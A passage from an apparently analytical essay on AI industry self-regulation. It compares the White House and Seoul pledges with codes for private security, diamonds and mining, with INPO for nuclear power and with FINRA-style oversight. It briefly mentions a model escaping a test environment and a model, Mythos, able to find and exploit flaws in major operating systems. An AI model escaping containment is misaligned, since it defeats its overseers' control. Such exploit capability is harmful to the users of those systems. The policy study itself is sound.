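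OpenAI also kept a promise when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without waiting for definitive evidence. A company looking for a way around its framework could have waited for that evidence before applying the stricter rules. Whether OpenAI kept another promise in the same release is disputed.

The most demanding promise in the Seoul text is to hold back a model that no safeguard can make acceptable. Anthropic came closest to acting on it in the first half of 2026, when it restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser. In June, it released a successor, Fable 5, to the public with added safeguards. Anthropic gave up sales to do this, so it did more than comply on paper. But any company would have had reason to fear blame if criminals had used its model to break into hospitals and banks, and Anthropic might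 have restricted Mythos even if it had signed nothing.

### What the differences between companies follow

Wang and colleagues found that early signers scored higher, as did members of the Frontier Model Forum. The two groups contain almost the same companies.

| Companies | Made the White House pledges | Forum member at the end of 2024 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | 74% |
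| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 37% |
| Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | No | 45% |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | 13% |

Inflection is the only company that signed early without joining the Forum, and it scored below the average of the companies that signed in September. This suggests that signing early does little by itself, but the evidence is a single company that had lost most of its staff. The scores also can't show whether joining the Forum improves a company's conduct, because the Forum has entry criteria and its members might have scored well anyway.

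A company's size is a poor guide to how well it keeps its commitments. Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, came last. IBM and Samsung, also very large, never published a full Seoul framework, while Magic, a small start-up, did. Large companies can more easily afford the staff to write such documents, but many evidently choose not to.

Precise promises are easier to check, and companies may keep them more often for that reason. Nine of the twelve frameworks appeared between the Seoul summit and March 2025, and it was easy to check whether a company had published one, though it was debatable whether xAI's draft counted. Even the scorers were unsure what would count as keeping the vaguest White House commitments. But the promise to detect insider threats is fairly precise, and only one company showed that it had kept it. Secrecy explains part of that result. Commercial incentives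 may explain another part, because a list of a model's abilities attracts customers and a programme for watching one's own engineers does not. The results for Responsible Care, which were better on accidents than on pollution, fit the same pattern.

Legal exposure is the hardest factor to assess because the relevant laws are so new. All five companies in the AI Safety Index that have published frameworks are American, but each first published one, at least in draft, before SB 53 existed. Grades also did not rise across the board in the law's first months. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, while Meta rose to D+ and Anthropic and Google DeepMind were unchanged. The institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use between the two editions, so the grades are not fully comparable. The law has so far had a clearer effect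 on the disputes, because watchdogs can now accuse a company of breaking the law as well as its own commitments.

No study isolates any of these causes, and there are too few companies to do it well. The White House pledges, the Seoul commitments and the AI Safety Index together cover only 28 companies. The six in the top row of the table above tend to be large, early to sign, close to regulators and under constant scrutiny, which makes the causes hard to separate.

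Comparing different promises made by the same companies avoids some of this difficulty. All 16 companies in the White House study reported their models' capabilities, but only Anthropic showed that it had a programme against insider threats. Differences in size, signing date or legal exposure cannot explain that gap, because the companies are the same in both cases. The kind of promise must therefore matter, although the study cannot show whether the other 15 companies neglected the insider-threat promise or kept it in private.

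## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The four older codes are much harder to compare with one another than two promises by the same AI company, because they cover different industries, bind different parties and carry different penalties. This makes it hard to tell which of their features worked. Even if a lesson can be drawn from the codes, it may not apply to AI.

### Four codes and too many differences

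| Code | Binds | Outside firms certify members | Campaign groups vote | Exclusion closes a market | Measured effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreux Document | States | No | No | No | None |
| ICoCA | Companies | Yes | Yes | Only where a buyer requires membership | None |
| Voluntary Principles | Companies | No | Yes | No | None |
| Kimberley Process | States | No | No | Yes | Probably fewer battles |

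Kimberley is the only code with a measured effect on harm, and the only one that shuts outsiders out of a whole market. The trade ban may well explain the effect. But Kimberley differs from ICoCA in every column, so comparing the two can't show which difference mattered. Even if researchers had measured how much harm all four codes prevented, many different answers would fit equally well, because they would have four figures and five unknowns (the effect of each of the four features, plus how a code with none of them would do).

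Some pairs of codes are more alike. In the table, Kimberley and Montreux differ only in the market column, and ICoCA and the Voluntary Principles differ mainly in certification. But nobody has measured harm under both codes in either pair, and the table leaves out other differences, such as Kimberley's trade statistics.

The existing studies also measure different things: battles for Kimberley, published policies for ICoCA and national laws for Montreux. Their results therefore can't be compared on a single scale.

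Companies also choose whether to join, which can make membership look more or less effective than it is. Dirtier chemical companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, while the mining companies in an industry council already worked in more peaceful areas. An analyst who sees members of an AI forum behaving well therefore can't correct for selection bias by guessing its direction.

Better evidence comes from changing one thing and leaving the rest alone, as in the Gujarat trial, where researchers chose at random which factories got independent auditors. Researchers can at least follow similar companies outside the code, as the Responsible Care studies did. They can also compare the same members before and after a code changes its rules. For instance, the Voluntary Principles have required companies to offer a complaints channel since January 2026, so a researcher could compare complaints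 at the same mines in 2025 and 2027.

There are too few AI developers for a trial like Gujarat's, but each one makes many promises, so an auditor could test the effect of auditing within a single company. Suppose a developer lists 60 promises that can be checked. The auditor picks 30 at random, tells the company it will check those, and then checks all 60. If the company has kept 27 of the announced promises and only 18 of the others, the most likely reason is that it expected the announced ones to be checked.

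### A dozen companies instead of hundreds

ICoCA had 189 member companies in April 2026. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) expects that an equivalent body for frontier AI would have perhaps a dozen.

Having only a few large AI developers makes breaches easier to find but harder to punish. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took roughly half a person-year, so a dozen like it would take about six person-years, which the industry could easily afford. But while ICoCA can expel a small guard company without much affecting its own future, an AI association that expelled Google would no longer oversee a large part of the industry. Kimberley participants had the same difficulty when they excluded the Republic of Congo but not Russia. Thomas acknowledges that each member would have "outsized political and cultural influence" and wants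 independent directors and a government agency to counter that influence.

Even a dozen developers may be too many if any one of them can release a dangerous model. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies to AI the unilateralist's curse, in which the most mistaken of several well-meaning actors decides for everybody. If each of twelve developers has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. In private security, by contrast, one firm's bad judgement mostly harms people near its own guards.

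### Rare disasters and people who can't know they are at risk

Private security guards hurt people often enough for a company to learn from its record of incidents. The disasters that AI safety frameworks address have not happened, so a developer can neglect its framework for years without visible consequences.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that competition already pushes developers to fix frequent faults. Customers notice when a chatbot invents a refund policy, and the developer that solves the problem wins their business. But hardly anyone switches to a developer because it has reduced a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe. A penalty after the event is also much less useful if the harm is irreversible or the company no longer exists to pay. These are strong reasons to check AI systems before release rather than rely on developers' concern for their reputations.

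AI does have lesser incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Civil aviation has a similar mix of common faults and rare disasters, and the law requires airlines to report lesser events so that others can learn from them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats this reporting system as a useful but imperfect model for AI. The value of such reporting would depend on whether small failures resemble large ones. People can probably learn something about losing control of a stronger model from a weaker one's escape from a test environment, but nobody knows how much.

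Complaints are also a weaker safeguard for AI, because people can't know in advance that a disaster will harm them. Trout mentions chatbots that reinforce a user's delusions, and this harm is an exception because the victim or a relative could complain through a channel much like ICoCA's.

Public concern partly makes up for this. Thomas reports that 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. But voters are unlikely to find out that a company skipped a test.

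### Fewer sellers and faster change

A mining company that is unhappy with its guards can usually hire others. But only a handful of companies sell the most capable AI models, and if none of them offers a safeguard that a buyer wants, the buyer has to accept a weaker model or do without the safeguard.

The difference is smaller than it looks, because large AI buyers evidently can switch suppliers. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Anthropic's break with the department. But buyers have little reason to switch for the sake of strangers' safety. Neither do security clients, since the person a guard shoots is rarely the one paying the guard. A conscientious security client can at least ask for ICoCA membership, while AI buyers have no comparable credential to ask for.

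The pace of change is a more serious difference. The rule about when a guard may fire at a car has needed little revision since 2010, while a test that was hard for one generation of models can be useless for the next. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* adds that experts disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly. A Kimberley-style veto over every change would leave AI standards badly out of date, and even ICoCA's pace would often be too slow.

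One solution comes from finance, where the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US brokers, can put minor rule changes into effect at once. The public then has 60 days to comment, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that oversees FINRA, can reverse the changes. The SEC must approve larger changes before they take effect, which often takes a few months. Thomas suggests the same two tracks for AI, so that experts could update a biology test quickly but could not drop it on their own.

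Some AI rules go out of date faster than others. A test for biological weapons risk may be outdated after six months, but a duty to wait 14 days before using a new model, or to report every incident, could stay useful for years. The codes for private security, mining and diamonds are a better guide to these longer-lasting rules.

### Restraint costs more in a race

Security companies compete on price, so a firm that trains its guards well may lose a contract, but it can bid again in a few years. An AI developer that pauses may fear falling behind for good. Trout points out that leaders of AI companies describe the race in existential terms, and that some of these companies are start-ups that need rapid growth to keep their investors.

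This changes the compliance condition, because the cost of keeping a promise now depends on how many rivals keep theirs. Suppose a developer has five rivals, and following a rule costs it $50 million directly, plus $40 million in lost business for each rival that ignores the rule. Breaking the rule would cost it an expected $150 million in penalties and lost standing.

| Rivals ignoring the rule | Cost of keeping it | Does keeping it pay? |
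|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 million | Yes |
| 2 | $130 million | Yes |
| 3 | $170 million | No |
| 5 | $250 million | No |

(These figures are invented.) If all six companies are in this position, the rule can last once everyone keeps it, because no company gains by breaking it. But no company gains by being the first to keep it either. A code for private security firms can grow one firm at a time, as ICoCA did, whereas an AI code may need nearly all the leading developers to join at once.

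*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models this kind of race formally. Developers choose whether to make a binding agreement to act safely, and either their peers or an institution punishes those who break it. The agreements led to good outcomes in every short race studied, while punishing all risk-taking, even by developers who had not promised to avoid it, sometimes did harm. This is encouraging only for voluntary codes with penalties, and the White House and Seoul pledges created none.

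### What the industries share

Outsiders have trouble seeing the work in both private security and AI. A guard post in South Sudan is remote and dangerous to visit, while a training run in San Francisco is protected by trade secrets and technically hard to understand. Thomas adds that some of what a regulator would need to know about a model is tacit knowledge that its engineers have never written down. So the finding from private security that documents reveal little about conduct probably applies at least as strongly to AI, as does the case for sending people inside to check.

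Governments also buy from and oversee both industries. A government customer can reward restraint, as the State Department did, or punish it, as the Pentagon did.

### INPO and the nuclear operators

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best counter-example to pessimism about industry codes. American utilities founded it after the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on the recommendation of a panel set up by President Carter. It belongs to the companies it inspects and keeps its ratings confidential. By the standards that campaigners apply to the Voluntary Principles, both features should make it ineffective.

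Yet every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has remained a member of INPO, which currently has 22 members. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) reports that INPO has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry. That is about 16 people per member, compared with two and a half people for METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. INPO monitors operating data, visits plants and gives each operator a report card with recommendations.

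Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes how the chief executives meet in private once a year and see a ranking from best to worst. An executive at the bottom has to face colleagues whose plants could suffer from an accident at his. The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026).

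The operators accept this because the public does not distinguish carefully between one company's reactor and another's, so an accident at one can hurt them all. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, takes its title from this dependence. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, and Germany decided to give up nuclear power.

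INPO also has strong backing from an insurer and the regulator. Plant operators jointly own the insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sells policies only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections to set their premiums. The regulator, the NRC, can revoke a plant's licence. Trout, citing Rees's book, reports that INPO once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by leaking damaging information to the NRC. INPO is evidently willing to break confidentiality when peer pressure fails.

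The evidence that INPO made plants safer is good but not conclusive. Camacho reports that the United States has had no nuclear accident since INPO began, and that a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology credited INPO's work with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. But serious accidents were rare anyway, the government tightened its own rules after 1979, and there are no non-members to compare with. INPO is a fifth case in which several features occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. It does show that an industry can run an intrusive inspection system without giving campaign groups a vote or publishing the results.

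Shared financial risk alone did not produce such a system. Since 1975, American law has required operators to contribute to each other's losses after a major accident. According to Trout, the operators set up an effective watchdog only after an accident and once they were paying premiums in advance.

### Which of INPO's conditions AI developers share

| Condition | US nuclear operators | Frontier AI developers |
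|---|---|---|
| Few companies | 22 members | Perhaps a dozen |
| One company's disaster hurts all | Yes | Probably, but untested |
| Cooperation costs little business | Largely true in 1979, when most utilities were local monopolies | No |
| Agreed measures of performance | Unplanned shutdowns, time at full power | Disputed |
| Candid ratings by peers | Yearly ranking | None known |
| Regulator that can stop operations | NRC licence | No US licence to lose |
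| Insurer that requires membership | Yes | No |

AI developers are clearly few in number too. Trout thinks they also share a reputation, and that a disaster at one company could set the whole industry back by a generation. This is plausible for a very large disaster, but after a smaller one, a developer may hope to gain its rival's customers. When California sued over the attack on Hugging Face, it sued only OpenAI.

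Competition between AI developers weakens the comparison most. A utility in Georgia lost no customers by teaching one in Ohio to run a safer reactor, but Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence because it might help competitors. Cooperation between rivals can also break competition law, since an agreement to delay new models might look like an agreement to restrict supply. Trout and Thomas both want the government to give developers legal protection when they work together on safety.

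The lack of a regulator matters nearly as much. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that the White House commission on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling, and that its co-chairman said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum could be a start but has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO.

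INPO's recruitment may preview the problem. Only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Many of the nine have roots in Silicon Valley, and they resemble AI start-ups more than the old utilities do. Some of the companies say it is too early to join, and most have yet to build a reactor. A former NRC official told Camacho that newcomers haven't seen INPO's benefits and are more likely to regard it as red tape.

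### The published case for an industry regulator

The most developed proposal would copy FINRA rather than INPO. More than 3,000 brokerage firms must belong to FINRA to trade. It can fine or ban them, and they can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts. Thomas argues that compulsory membership would stop careful labs from being at a disadvantage, because every lab would face the same rules. Industry fees would pay for experts whom the government can't afford, and an agency would have the final say.

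Critics of the finance model mostly object to how it developed. The Cato Institute (2026) recounts that self-regulation of brokers left gaps, and that Congress responded in 1975 by giving the SEC much more power over the private bodies. Authority gradually moved to the government, which Cato sees as a reason not to copy the model. Someone who wants strong oversight could conclude instead that a private body can do useful work while the state learns to supervise it. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts a role for private bodies in AI regulation but warns against a system that favours a few established companies.

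On that last point, Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars, so the cost of compliance would keep hardly anyone out. This is convincing for companies that train the largest models, but less convincing for smaller developers who publish their models openly and would have to follow rules written by their competitors.

The companies' current plan lacks the features on which Thomas's argument depends. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027 without government oversight, as The Information first reported. They had wanted federal involvement, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says that the body would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors,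 but that nobody has specified its enforcement powers. Meta will probably be outside the first round of evaluations (李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). In the invented race above, one or two such absences might be tolerable, but not a third.

Certified auditors would still improve on pure self-regulation. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that several technical methods of proving how a company runs its models are worthless under pure self-regulation, because no independent party vouches for the proof. It adds that a consortium with accredited laboratories or independent auditors could do better.

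### The case for leaving it to companies, and the case against

Some writers defend self-regulation without a supervisor. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) argues that critics who list the failings of AI companies must also show that a government would do better. That demand is fair, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes it harder to meet. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, likewise prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls.

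But *Nirvana AI Governance* finds that self-regulation works especially well when users can see the improvement and want it. Catastrophic risk doesn't meet that condition, since users can't see whether a safeguard against biological weapons has improved. The danger that politicians would control an agency is as much a reason to make the agency independent as it is to have no agency.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that AI companies define safety, test themselves and interpret the results. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in May 2025, no outside body could demand a justification. California's law and METR's reviews have since weakened this objection, but no outside body can block a policy change. Members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) also wrote their own rules, but they could not opt out of regulation by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission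 (NRC).

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argued that voluntary schemes could build the machinery for later law but would probably not be enough on their own. This fits the history of safety frameworks fairly well, since they were voluntary until California made them compulsory.

The last dispute is over whether to use analogies at all. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, because of the potential for catastrophe. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) recommends asking which functions AI needs, such as setting standards or monitoring risks, rather than which institution is best to copy. Microsoft has an interest in the answer, but its advice helps to avoid arguments about whether AI is "like" uranium. However, a function may work only in the conditions where it developed. AI developers could quickly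 introduce closed-door rankings like INPO's, but the lowest-ranked company would have no licence to lose and no insurer to satisfy, and several of its rivals might welcome its poor result.
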